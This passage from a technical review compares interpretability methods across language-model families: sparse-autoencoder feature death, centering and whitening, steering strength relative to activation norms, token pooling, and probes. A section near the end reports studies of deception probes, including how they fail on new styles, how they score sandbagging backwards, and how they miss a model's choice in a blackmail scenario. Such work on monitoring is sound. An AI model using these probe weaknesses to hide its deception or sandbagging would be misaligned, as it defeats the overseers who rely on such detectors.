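Many researchers add an auxiliary loss, AuxK, which trains dead features to reproduce what the live ones miss. But AuxK also ignores negative scores, so it can't train the features that most need reviving. It helps indirectly, by keeping other features alive. As the leading features shrink, features with low positive scores enter the top k, and some live features' scores fall below zero in the process. AuxK largely prevents these extra deaths, which are common at a γ of 10 to 20. At 30 and above, most of the permanently dead features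 had negative scores from the start, so AuxK has little to prevent.

### Subtracting the mean

If the offset causes the deaths, removing it before training should prevent them. Simon and colleagues did this by starting b at the centre of the activations. In ESM3's middle layer, where γ is about 8, roughly 75% of features were dead after ordinary training and roughly 25% after training with AuxK, while the centred SAE had almost no dead features at any point in training. In AlphaFold3, centring cut the share of features dead before training from 98% to under 5%. This is much better evidence of causation than the correlations, because the researchers changed only the suspected cause.

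The revived features were also useful. On ESM3, Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known biological concepts had a feature that detected them well. A centred SAE with 2,048 features covered 100 of them, while an uncentred SAE with 8,192 features covered 73.

How the center is calculated matters, because a few tokens with enormous activation vectors can pull the mean far from where most tokens lie. In one layer of ModernBERT, a recent language model of the BERT type, 55% of SAE features were dead before training when the activations weren't centered. Subtracting the mean, the usual method, raised this to 89%. Subtracting the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors, lowered it to zero.

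### Layers that need whitening

Centering failed on the middle layer of one model in the suite, Evo1, which processes DNA. Even with centering, 73% of features were dead before training and about 58% were dead afterwards. Four of Evo1's 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance. Features that line up with those four directions score highest on every input, so the others never make the top k.

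Whitening removes this imbalance. It rotates the activations onto their principal components and divides each component by its standard deviation, so that every direction varies equally. After whitening, no features were dead at the start in Evo1 or in the few early layers of other models that had the same problem. Standardizing each original coordinate still left 49% of features dead in Evo1, because coordinates that rise and fall together concentrate their variance in a few directions.

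A drawback of whitening is that the SAE has to reconstruct low-variance directions as accurately as high-variance ones, whether or not the low-variance ones contain anything of interest. On language models, the tradeoff seems worthwhile by at least one measure. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Saraswatula and Klindt (2025) tested how well the single best SAE feature could detect a given concept. Whitening raised the score from 0.754 to 0.809 for TopK SAEs but made reconstruction slightly less accurate.

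### How much of this applies to language models

Simon and colleagues trained an SAE with no dead features on every language model in their suite. The severe failures were all in biology and vision models. Before centering, 33% of features were dead in GPT-2's layer 11 and 67% in one layer of ModernBERT, but centering brought both to zero. Feature death from constant offsets therefore seems easy to fix for someone auditing a chatbot.

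Only 87 of the suite's 454 combinations came from language models, though: GPT-2, two small Pythia models and two sizes of ModernBERT. The suite included no Llama, Qwen or Gemma model, so we can't tell from it how γ behaves in the families that auditors mostly study.

Features can die in large numbers in a modern language model if the SAE reads something other than the residual stream. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, trained an SAE with about a million features on the attention outputs of Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors that an attention step adds to the residual stream. Of these features, 87% were dead. Attention outputs spread over the equivalent of about 60% of the available dimensions, against about 90% for the residual stream (after Wang and colleagues had excluded rare, extremely long vectors). They reduced the dead share to below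 1% by starting the features in directions where the outputs vary and using an optimizer that doesn't update inactive features. At this dictionary size, the improved start alone still left many features dead, so the geometry was only part of the problem. Wang and colleagues regard the causal question as unresolved.

### Spikes that survive centering

Centering does not remove massive activations. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on ten language models after subtracting the mean. In most of the models, a single principal component still accounted for more than 93% of the variance. The SAEs appeared to train well, but the usual measures of their quality were misleading.

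Researchers commonly report the share of variance an SAE reproduces. For Qwen-2.5-7B this share was 99.96%, but everything outside the dominant component makes up only about 0.11% of that model's variance. The SAE missed 33% of this remainder, where most information about the text presumably lies, and that lowered the reported share by only 0.04 percentage points.

Researchers also rank features by importance, setting each to zero and recording how much the model's predictions worsen. When they retrained the SAEs for GPT-2, Qwen and three Pythia models from a different random start, about half of all features recurred, but almost none of the 50 most important did.

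For example, suppose the dominant component points along (1, 0) and the SAE has to reconstruct (12, 0). It can use a single feature pointing along (1, 0) with an activation of 12. It can also use two features, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), with an activation of 10 each, because their second coordinates cancel. Both reconstructions are exact and TopK training doesn't favor either, so different runs learn different sets of features. Setting the first feature of the pair to zero leaves (6, −8). The model then receives a large −8 that was never in its activations, so its predictions get worse and the feature looks vital. Delisle and Tan tested this explanation by removing only the part of each top feature that is perpendicular to the dominant component. On the four models they checked, that alone caused 88% to 100% of the damage.

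An SAE that penalizes large activations favours the single feature because it needs an activation of only 12, while the pair needs a total of 20. The table shows how many of the top 50 features recurred in another run, both for TopK SAEs and for an older type of SAE that has this penalty.

| Model | Variance on the dominant component | Top 50 recurring, TopK | Top 50 recurring, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
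| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6% | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 56% | 97% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 10% | 98.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.7% | 10% | 97% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.4% | 9% | 96.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 80.5% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 90% | 95% |

As the geometric view predicts, the same recipe works on one family of language models and fails on another, in line with a measurable property of their activations. Llama fits less neatly, probably because its spikes occur almost entirely on the marker at the start of a text. Leaving out the first position reduced the dominant component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only to 99.7% in Qwen. In the right-hand column, which uses a different type of SAE, the gap between families disappears even though the activations are the same, so the failure depends on both the geometry and the recipe.

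The size of the effect also depends on how one measures importance. Delisle and Tan repeated the GPT-2 ranking, this time replacing each feature's activation with other values it takes when active instead of with zero, and 83% of the top 50 features recurred without any correction. Only 27.5% did in Pythia-1.4B, so the problem there is harder to dismiss as a product of the measurement.

One remedy, which resembles centering, is to remove the dominant component, train the SAE on what is left, and add the component back to the output. With this change, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models. Error outside the component fell by 33.9% in Qwen and by less than 5% in the other models. For an existing SAE, ranking only the features that don't overlap with the component worked about as well. The overlapping features made up less than 4% of the live ones.

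Many published SAEs already avoid the worst of this problem. Llama Scope, the original Gemma Scope and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 all have nearly the same error inside and outside the dominant component, at least when it is measured on inputs as the SAEs process them. On raw activations, the error of Alibaba's Qwen Scope appears about 99 times higher outside the component, but the difference almost disappears after removing the most extreme 0.8% of activation vectors, and its developers removed such vectors before training. An auditor who skips that step would be applying the SAE to vectors of a kind excluded from its training.

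The correction did much less to improve performance on tasks, which matters more for safety work than whether features recur. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers on 20 SAE features to recognize sentiment, news topics and emotions. The correction changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model. They also tried to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" by altering five of its top features. The correction raised the success rate from 0% to 37.5% in Pythia-1.4B, but only to 2% in Qwen-2.5-7B. In Gemma-2-2B, the rate was 64% to 65% with or without it. This is only one grammatical task, but if the dominant component were the main reason Qwen's features steer so much worse than Gemma's, removing it should have closed more of the gap.

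### Reading neurons without a dictionary

Some researchers now propose reading a model's individual neurons, the units inside each layer's feed-forward step, instead of using SAEs. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimated that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. The broadest test across model families so far, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), covered 23 open models. It measured how many neurons a model needs for each token but did not establish whether a person could say what those neurons do.

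## The case for geometry: scale, first tokens and averages

Training gives a sparse autoencoder some chance to adjust to a model that is hard to fit, but steering vectors are applied without a similar step. Whether a given steering strength has a mild effect or ruins the model's output depends on the length of the model's own activation vectors.

Those lengths differ widely between model families. Sadeghi and Becker measured the norm, or length, of the residual stream at the layers they steered and found it was about 10 in Llama-3.1-8B, 40 in Qwen3.5-9B and 40,000 in Gemma-3-12B. A steering vector of length 1 is therefore about 10% of the norm in Llama, 2.5% in Qwen and 0.0025% in Gemma.

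### Steering by a share of the norm

One remedy is to set the strength as a share of the norm:

h → h + c · |h| · d

Here d is a steering direction of length 1, |h| is the norm of the vector to be changed, and c is the length of the push as a share of that norm. Suppose a push of length 5 works well in a model whose vectors have a norm of 50, so c is 10%. In a model whose vectors have a norm of 5,000, the same push is only 0.1% of the norm and may have no visible effect. Keeping c at 10% raises the length of the push to 500.

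Sadeghi and Becker used this formula but still had to treat Gemma differently. They compared steering directions at a fixed side effect, defined as the average change in the model's next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences. They set the permitted side effect for Llama and Qwen by steering at 10% of the norm. Steering Gemma at 10% produced a side effect about 100 times larger, so they used 1% instead.

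A rough calculation from their figures suggests why. Llama's vectors have 4,096 coordinates with a variance of 0.01 each, so a vector typically lies about 6.4 from the average of its class, and its norm is 10. Gemma's vectors have 3,840 coordinates with a variance of 4,000 to 7,000 each, so the typical distance is 3,900 to 5,200, and the norm is 40,000. Most of a Gemma vector is therefore shared by all the texts in a class, and only about a tenth of its length distinguishes one text from another. A push of 10% of the norm is about 16% of the typical distance in Llama, but in Gemma it is roughly as large as everything that distinguishes the texts. Reducing the push in Gemma to 1% of the norm makes it 8% to 10% of the typical distance, which is closer to the Llama figure. If this explanation is right, the spread of the activations is a better unit for steering than their norm.

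### An audit with and without corrections

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, examined how much choices like these can change a conclusion. They audited 17 models from five developers, ranging from 0.6 billion to 72 billion parameters. They steered toward concepts such as Paris with the usual difference of averages, using neutral sentences for comparison.

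The first experiment used five sizes of Qwen3. It added the difference vector at its original length, multiplied by a fixed number, at a fixed layer, and measured how much more probable the concept's first token became. The effect grew steadily from the smallest model to the one with 14 billion parameters. This doesn't show that larger models are easier to steer, because the strength of the intervention relative to the norm also differed between models. The difference vector's length ranged from 12% to 27% of the norm, with no regular relation to model size.

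The corrected procedure sets strength as a share of the norm. It uses some concepts to choose the layer and strength, and others to test them. It measures how much steering favours words for the target (Paris) over words for a matched control (Tokyo). Steering then worked at every model size, with no significant trend. The estimated slope was 0.31 per doubling of model size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73), so a moderate rise remains possible.

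Wu and colleagues conclude that correcting any one of three choices (the units, the measure of success, or the layer and strength) removes the apparent trend, but their breakdown of the causes used the stricter measure of success throughout. With that measure, the slope was 0.22, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.62, even with uncorrected units and a fixed layer. Changing the measure was therefore enough to make the trend insignificant, and we can't tell how much of the original rise came from the units. The audit is a good reason to distrust comparisons at raw strengths, but it doesn't show that differences in norm produced this trend.

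The corrections also left large differences between families. Phi-3.5-mini and Qwen3-4B are nearly the same size, but their corrected effects were 29.4 and 6.9. Only the Phi model had been through instruction training, so this gap may have little to do with architecture. Wu and colleagues also caution that an equal share of the norm is not necessarily an equal dose.

### Strength 2 in Llama, strength 60 in Qwen

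Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, steered models along a direction that separates moral questions about rules from moral questions about consequences. In Qwen2.5-7B, the steering strength was 60, or 14% of the norm at the steered layer, which was about 430. Shi chose a strength of 2 in Llama-3.1-8B to match that percentage, and found that steering then had similar effects in the two models. However, Shi tabulates steering results only for Qwen.

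The length of a push matters even when its direction is random. At strength 40 in Qwen, a push in the chosen direction shifted the balance between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" by an average of 1.72 on a logarithmic scale. Two pushes of the same length in random directions shifted it by 0.78 and 0.64, about 40% as much. Someone comparing models without controlling the length of the push could easily mistake this general disturbance for the effect of a concept.

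Shi attributes Qwen's large norm to storing the model at 4 bits, which would have inflated it from about 50. This is doubtful, because 4-bit storage doesn't seem to have inflated Llama's norm. Shi's steering strength of 2 was 14% of the norm in Llama, which implies a norm of about 14, close to the 10 that Sadeghi and Becker measured a few layers later in the same model. Rounding makes some weights slightly too large and others slightly too small, so it has no obvious way to multiply activations by eight. Wu and colleagues also found nearly the same steering effect in Qwen3-32B at 8 bits and at 16 (4.9 and 4.3), although 8-bit rounding is much milder than 4-bit.

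Shi did not repeat the experiment at full precision, so the cause is unresolved. One possible cause is the first token. Raman and colleagues found two extreme values on Qwen2.5-7B's first token, which give its vector a length of at least 10,700. If the other 27 vectors in a 28-token prompt each had a length of 50, the average length would be about 430. This explanation is only a guess, because Shi collected activations at the last token and may have averaged the lengths there too.

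### How one token can swamp an average

Many methods average the activation vectors of a text's tokens into a single vector, a step called pooling. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) measured the ratio of the first token's vector length to that of the other tokens, at the layer where the ratio is highest. The ratio was about 310 in Llama-3.1-8B and 203 in Mistral-7B, but only 3 to 6 in five sizes of Qwen3.5.

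If the first vector in a 100-token text has a length of 310 and the other 99 each have a length of 1, the first token contributes far more to the average than the rest combined. The other 99 add up to a vector of length 99 if they all point the same way, and of about 10 if they point in unrelated directions and largely cancel. If the first vector is only 4 times as long as each of the others, as in Qwen3.5, it contributes less than half as much as the rest, even when they largely cancel.

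The ratio of 310 is compatible with Llama 3.1's maximum of about 300 if ordinary vectors are very short in the early layers. The ratio peaks at layer 2, and if the first token's vector has a length of about 300 there, an ordinary vector has a length of about 1. By the middle layers, where Sadeghi and Becker found a norm of 10, a first-token vector of the same length would be only about 30 times as long as an ordinary one. Gemma-3-12B's vectors are thousands of times longer than Llama's, but its first-token ratio peaks at only 11 because its ordinary vectors are long too.

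A linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens has the same weakness, because the average of the scores equals the score of the average vector. Suppose the first token always scores 300 and the others score between −1 and 1. The first token then adds 3 to the average for a 100-token text but only 0.3 for a 1,000-token text, so the probe would rate the shorter text as more suspicious whatever the two contain. Leaving the first token out of the average avoids this if the model has no spikes at other tokens.

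Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest that averaging does little harm once special tokens are excluded. They rebuilt their probes from vectors averaged over only the tokens of the answer or the review. Compared with reading the last token alone, AUROC fell by 0.007 to 0.016 for truthfulness and rose by 0.006 to 0.015 for sentiment, and most of these differences were not statistically significant. Excluding special tokens removes Llama's start marker and its spike, but Qwen3.5-9B has little spike to remove because its first-token ratio is about 3.

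### Gemma's reversed result

The clearest case in which pooling changed a conclusion comes from the main experiment of Gahtan and colleagues. They wanted to know how many distinct states a text passes through as it moves up the layers of a model. For each of 16 models, they averaged the vectors of all tokens in each of 10,000 passages, layer by layer. They then compared every pair of layers with a similarity score called centered kernel alignment. It is 1 if two layers arrange the passages in the same pattern, apart from a rotation or a change of scale, and 0 if the patterns are unrelated. The effective depth of a model with L layers is

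D = L / (1 + 2 · Σ (1 − k/L) · r(k))

where r(k) is the average similarity of layers that are k steps apart, and the sum runs from k = 1 to L − 1. With two layers, this reduces to 2 / (1 + r), which is 1 if the layers match perfectly and 2 if they have nothing in common.

In real models, D is far below L because each layer only adds to a running sum. Gahtan and colleagues proved that even if every layer's contribution were unrelated to all the others, D would be 2L/(L + 1), just under 2. They used this value as a reference, and fifteen of the models fell 21% to 44% below it, which means that their layers were more alike than unrelated additions would make them. Gemma-3-12B was about 17% above it.

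That result alone could suggest that Gemma uses its layers in a fundamentally different way. Gahtan and colleagues repeated the measurement with two other ways of turning a passage into a vector: using only the second token, and averaging all the tokens after rescaling each one's vector to the same length. The table shows how far each model then fell below the reference. A minus sign means the result was above it.

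| Model | Peak first-token ratio | All tokens averaged | Second token only | Tokens rescaled, then averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.5 | 41% | 35% | 41% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.4 | 41% | 16% | 44% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 11 | −17% | 42% | 34% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 25 | 26% | 14% | 42% |
| Mistral-7B | 203 | 21% | 33% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 310 | 24% | 41% | 41% |

Rescaling the tokens did more than correct Gemma's sign. The other five models in the table had ranged from 21% to 41%, and after rescaling they all lay between 41% and 44%. Much of what looked like a difference between families came from the lengths of individual token vectors. (Some differences remain. The four smaller Pythia models ended at 30% to 40%.)

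Something other than the first token may have reversed Gemma's result. Llama's ratio is almost thirty times higher, yet its result never changed sign. In these models, a token's vector depends only on the text up to that point, so a marker at the start has the same vector in every passage. The similarity score subtracts the average over passages, which cancels the marker's contribution, at least when the passages have the same number of tokens. Uneven vector lengths among Gemma's ordinary tokens would explain the reversal just as well. The test with the second token can't distinguish between these explanations, because it discards all the other tokens along with the first. An average that left out only the first token would be more informative.

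The reversal also develops during training. With random weights, Gemma-3-4B fell 44% below the reference, like an ordinary model, but the trained version fell only 2% below. An auditor therefore can't determine from a model's design alone whether pooling will be safe.

### Similarity scores and differences of averages

Pooled vectors can look alike for the same reason as the vectors in XLNet, where one large coordinate dominated cosine similarity. Suppose two texts have the pooled vectors (100, u) and (100, v), where only u and v depend on the text. If u and v each have length 10 and stand at right angles, then

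cosine = (100 · 100 + u · v) / (100² + 10²) = 10,000 / 10,100 = 0.99

After we subtract the shared 100, the similarity is 0. If an auditor skipped this step and searched for conversations similar to a known attack, nearly every conversation would appear similar.

The same two vectors show how setting steering strength as a fraction of the norm can go wrong. Each has a norm of about 100.5, so a 10% push has a length of about 10, which is as large as the entire text-dependent part.

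Subtracting one group's average from another's removes anything the groups have in common, but in Gemma the difference vector still has these problems. Sadeghi and Becker scored texts with the plain difference between class averages, and the AUROC was 0.596 for truthfulness and 0.631 for sentiment, not far above guessing. After they corrected for the covariance within each class, the best directions reached 0.968 and 0.978. The concepts were easy to read, but most of the difference vector's length lay along directions that vary widely for other reasons.

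The plain difference still worked for steering in Gemma, even though uneven directions had made it nearly useless as a detector. At the permitted level of side effects, it changed Gemma's preference for true answers over false ones about as much as the corresponding vector did in Qwen, and more than in Llama. A poor detection score is therefore not a reliable reason to reject a steering vector.

### Length affects steering more than probing

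Some steering methods try to avoid the problem of scale by rotating an activation vector toward a concept without changing its length. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) justifies this on the grounds that last-token norms hardly vary within a layer. In the four models studied, their standard deviation was 2.5% to 7.3% of the mean.

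Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, found that this holds for some model families but not others. They measured last-token norms three-quarters of the way through the layers of seven models, on ten kinds of text. The standard deviation averaged 6% to 9% of the mean in the Llama and Qwen models and 53% in Gemma-2-9B. They suspect that Gemma's extra normalization steps are responsible. Gemma 3 may behave differently, at least in some layers. The variances Sadeghi and Becker report for Gemma-3-12B imply that the norm varies by at most about 13% within a class.

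The variation also depends on which tokens are included. When Aparin and Gaintseva included every prompt token, it rose from 7% to 479% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 8% to 140% in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, largely because of the first positions. On tokens the models generated themselves, it was only 11% and 12.5%, respectively. A statistic from whole prompts would make Qwen look far more variable than Gemma, although Qwen varies less on the tokens that matter most for steering.

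Ordinary steering changes a vector's angle and its length together. Suppose the cosine between h and the steering direction is q, and a researcher wants to raise it to t. Aparin and Gaintseva derive the strength this takes:

a = |h| · (t · √(1 − q²) / √(1 − t²) − q)

If q is 0 and t is 0.5, then a is 0.58 times the norm. That is about 6 in a model with a norm of 10 and about 23,000 in one with a norm of 40,000. The push also makes the vector 15% longer, or 40% longer if t is 0.7.

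To separate the two effects, Aparin and Gaintseva held the angle fixed and varied only the length. With t at 0.7, making the steered vectors 20% longer than the originals reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 compared with leaving their length unchanged. The measures of truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points. In these tests, the angle largely determined how strongly the model expressed the concept, while the length affected the model's fluency.

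For probes, the same study is evidence against the geometric view. Aparin and Gaintseva trained one set of linear probes on raw activation vectors, another on vectors rescaled to length 1, and a third on only the vectors' lengths, or norms. Across seven models and four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, the rescaled probes were almost exactly as accurate as the raw ones, and the norm-only probes did little better than chance. This was true even in Gemma, where the norms vary most. The datasets don't include deception by AI agents, and every probe was tested on the model it was trained on. But if a probe trained on Gemma for one of these concepts works poorly, the variation in Gemma's norms is probably not the reason.

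## The case for training: failures that geometry does not explain

If erratic vector lengths didn't cause a probe's failure, the training view offers two other explanations. Models may do the same task in different ways, so a tool that relies on one way won't work on a model that uses another. Or the tool may have learned the wrong thing from its examples, in which case it can fail even if the model stays the same.

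### Steering examples that disagree

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis by Joschka Braun, directly tests length against direction. Braun steered Llama 2-7B-Chat toward 36 behaviours, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. He ran each training question through the model twice, once with the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the opposite answer, and recorded the answer token's activation vector at layer 13. The steering vector was the average difference between the two activations over 250 pairs. Braun then measured whether steering raised the score of the desired answer relative to the other on 500 new questions.

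The steering vector pushed the model the wrong way on about a third of the questions. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

Uneven lengths could cause trouble here, because one fixed push would be too strong for some questions and too weak for others. But relative to their average, the lengths of the difference vectors varied about as much for behaviours that were easy to steer as for those that were hard. What set the behaviours apart was direction, which shows up in the ratio

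M = (average of |Δ_i|) / |s|, with s = average of Δ_i

Here Δ_i is the difference vector for pair i, and s is the steering vector. M is 1 when all the differences point the same way, and it rises when they point in different directions, because they partly cancel and make s shorter. M was about 2 for the most steerable behaviours and above 4 for the least steerable. When all the differences have equal length, their average cosine with s is exactly 1/M, so these values correspond to about 0.5 and less than 0.25. Even for the most steerable behaviours, then, a typical difference vector points about 60 degrees away from the steering vector.

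Braun compared seven kinds of training prompt, some with added instructions or worked examples, and found none consistently better than the others. Two kinds could give steering vectors for the same behaviour with a cosine similarity of only 0.07, yet the vectors from each kind pushed 29% to 43% of the questions the wrong way. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one kind were mostly hard with the others. The thesis cites Tan and colleagues, who found that behaviours that are hard to steer in Llama 2-7B-Chat tend to be hard to steer in Qwen-14B-Chat too, so differences between the model families can't explain these shared failures.

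The thesis can't show how extreme activation values affect a recipe that includes them, because its design kept them out. It recorded only the answer token, which mostly avoids Llama 2-7B's massive activations, and subtracted one member of each pair from the other, which removes any constant offset.

Braun's experiment also provides little evidence about uneven variance. For behaviours that were hard to steer, the two groups of vectors overlapped along the steering vector, but a trained classifier separated them completely. That separation doesn't show that the behaviour was readable all along and hidden by noisy directions, because Braun scored the classifier on the same 1,000 vectors used to train it. With 4,096 coordinates, a linear classifier can split almost any 1,000 points into any two groups.

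### Probes that learn the wrong contrast

The clearest evidence that training data alone can break a probe comes from Google's Gemma 3 models. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of at least 0.998 for deception probes on clean test data, across models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Their performance collapsed when the style of the texts changed. After the researchers added varied styles to the probes' training data, average AUROC was 0.979 to 0.983, even on styles absent from that data.

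The linear probe worked once it was retrained on varied data, even though the model's outliers and vector lengths had not changed, so neither can have caused the earlier failure. The narrow data had let the probe rely on features that happened to go with deception in one style. Larger models also seemed harder to monitor with the narrow data but not with the varied data, so someone who compared two sizes of Gemma using only the narrow data would have attributed a fault in the probe to the models.

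The same paper attributes poor transfer between domains to "geometry", but it uses the word differently from here, to describe how a model arranges different kinds of deception. It found that no single direction captures deception well. The best one reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, and a good probe needed at least five dimensions. This could be true of a model with no outliers.

Probes trained on one kind of deception can rank examples of another kind backwards. *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes*, a forum post, describes probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. AUROC was roughly 0.16 to 0.27 in all five Llama and Gemma models, far below the 0.5 expected by chance. Reversing the scores would have given respectable results, but knowing to reverse them requires labelled examples of sandbagging. Because the scores were backwards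 in both families, the cause is probably the data rather than a difference between Llama and Gemma.

Model families sometimes differ in what misleads a probe. Another forum post, *A deception probe result changed*, replaced each full response with a fixed sentence announcing the chosen answer. This raised AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B but had almost no effect on Gemma.

Some evidence suggests that the probes instead pick up the topic or surface features of the text. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, suspected that its own probe partly detected text about deception rather than deceptive text. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* found that the directions a probe weights most heavily appear to encode surface features of its training source. The researchers had a language model judge which principal components looked relevant to deception in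 general, and trained the probe on those alone. This closed 78% of the gap to the best possible selection on a test about insider trading, but only 25% on sandbagging.

Anthropic got a similar result with detectors that don't depend on a fixed calculation over raw activations. Its researchers induced open-weight models to lie in 12 settings, then fine-tuned the same models to answer whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in fine-tuning, but was only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Fine-tuning changes the model's own weights, so it can adapt to activations that are hard for a linear probe to use. These detectors also generalized poorly, which suggests that the main difficulty is the variety of lies.

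### Probes that describe the situation

An auditor may want a probe to raise an alarm before a model acts. Fomin, David and LeVi, in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (2026), tested three methods for this, each on a different model family, and none worked reliably.

The first method used the direction that separates a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from the original. It told the two models apart perfectly (AUROC 1.000), but its score never crossed the threshold in any of the 143 contexts recorded just before the model's turn or the 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe text.

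Fomin and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of an unsafe opening. The probes identified the subject area of the prompt almost perfectly (0.999). The best probe for predicting what the model would do next reached 0.801, and it was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. When trained on one subject area and tested on another, the probes did no better than that guess in five of the six pairings.

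Fomin and colleagues applied emotion vectors to Gemma-3-27B in a scenario where the model could resort to blackmail. The readings made sense as descriptions of the scene. But when two prompts began identically and then diverged, the readings over the shared text were indistinguishable, as they must be, because a token's activations depend only on the text up to that point. Steering with emotions also looked less special when they compared it with steering toward cats, weather, sports and geography.

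A probe that separates its training groups almost perfectly evidently has no numerical problem on those groups. The Llama probes had learned to detect the subject instead of the behaviour. The Qwen result is less conclusive, because a fixed threshold also fails if activations shift or change length between contexts.

### Steering methods that work on few families

These failures occur within a single model. The broadest study of differences between model families is *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025), which tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families.

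One method, DoLa, is supposed to make answers more factual. It uses the logit lens to get a prediction q_early from an earlier layer and compares it with the final prediction:

score(token) = log(q_final(token) / q_early(token))

If the probability of "Canberra" rises from 5% to 30% between the two layers and that of "Sydney" rises from 30% to 35%, the ratios are 6 and 1.17. DoLa therefore picks Canberra, although the model gives Sydney a slightly higher final probability. This depends on the correct answer's probability growing by a larger factor in the late layers than the wrong answer's.

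The original DoLa study reported results only for the first generation of Llama. On a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, Da Silva and colleagues found that DoLa raised that model's accuracy from 26% to 32% and Pythia-6.9B's from 23% to 26%. Accuracy didn't change for five of the other eight models and fell for three, including Qwen2-72B, which dropped from 44% to 39%. In the four models they plotted, correct and incorrect answers began to rise at the same layer, so comparing with earlier layers gave little information.

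This looks like a difference in how models compute. Llama 1 and Llama 2 at 7 billion parameters both have spikes in the thousands, yet DoLa helped the first and did almost nothing for the second. Da Silva and colleagues suspected that a late phase of training on better data was responsible, and tested this on published checkpoints of OLMo. The late rise was already present after 100 billion tokens, long before that phase, so the explanation doesn't hold, at least for OLMo.

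The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, are meant to replace worked examples in a prompt. Given the prompt "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a model will probably continue with "slow". A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) on such prompts. Researchers add it to the residual stream when the model processes a prompt without examples. A task vector is a whole activation vector from a prompt with examples, and it replaces the corresponding vector in a prompt without them. Da Silva and colleagues tried both methods on 11 tasks. The table gives the share of model-task combinations in which steering reached a given fraction of the accuracy the model achieves with five examples.

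| Fraction of five-example accuracy | Function vectors, default settings | Function vectors, after search | Task vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

The search covered strengths from 0.5 to 64 and between 2 and 1,024 attention heads. It more than doubled the success rate at the 90% level, so some of the apparent differences between models came from unsuitable settings. Because the search varied strength and heads together, we can't tell how much of the gain is due to scale. Scale doesn't explain one failure in Mistral-7B, where a vector for naming capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads, about a tenth of the total. Nearly half of the combinations still fell short of 90% after the search.

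Da Silva and colleagues looked for a pattern in the models' layers, heads, vocabularies, attention types and activation functions, and found none. The exception was Gemma-2-9B, in which the logit lens gave one token a probability of nearly 1 in early layers. They did not compare the models' outliers or norms, so geometry may still explain much of the spread.

### Steering without a readable answer

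*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compared whether the logit lens could read the answer with whether function vectors could steer the model on the same task. It covered 12 tasks and six models, the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Nadaf counted steering as successful if accuracy exceeded 10%, and the lens as successful if the right token was among its top ten in more than 10% of cases at some layer. Both succeeded in 58 of the 72 combinations of task and model. In ten, steering worked but the lens could not read the answer. The reverse happened in only three, all in Mistral.

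In the most striking case, naming capitals with the base Llama model, steering reached 88% accuracy while the lens never exceeded 5.6%. Nadaf then trained a correction for the lens that rescales and shifts each coordinate separately. This should correct constant offsets and oversized coordinates, but it closed only one of 14 gaps (this part of the paper counts more than the original ten). The correction can't undo a rotation, so the answer could still be present in other directions. A small neural network did recover the answer in five of the original ten cases.

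Nadaf also applied the lens after steering, and the results differed between model families. In the instruction-trained Mistral model, the lens's success rate at naming an object's colour rose from 1% to 92%. In Llama and Gemma, the lens's reading hardly changed in the cases where steering had worked without a readable answer. Nadaf suggests that the steering vectors write the answer directly into Mistral's residual stream, but change how Llama and Gemma process the text.

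Differences in scoring may account for some of this. At the last layer, the logit lens reproduces the model's own next-token prediction, so if the correct answer is the next token, it has to appear there. Yet for capitals in the base Llama model, the lens score after steering never exceeded 7.8%. The steering score counts the answer anywhere in five generated tokens, while the lens score counts only one particular token in the first position. If Llama writes another word first, or uses a different token for the same city, steering succeeds and the lens appears to fail. Until someone scores both the same way, the contrast with Mistral is weak evidence of a different mechanism.

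### The Jacobian lens

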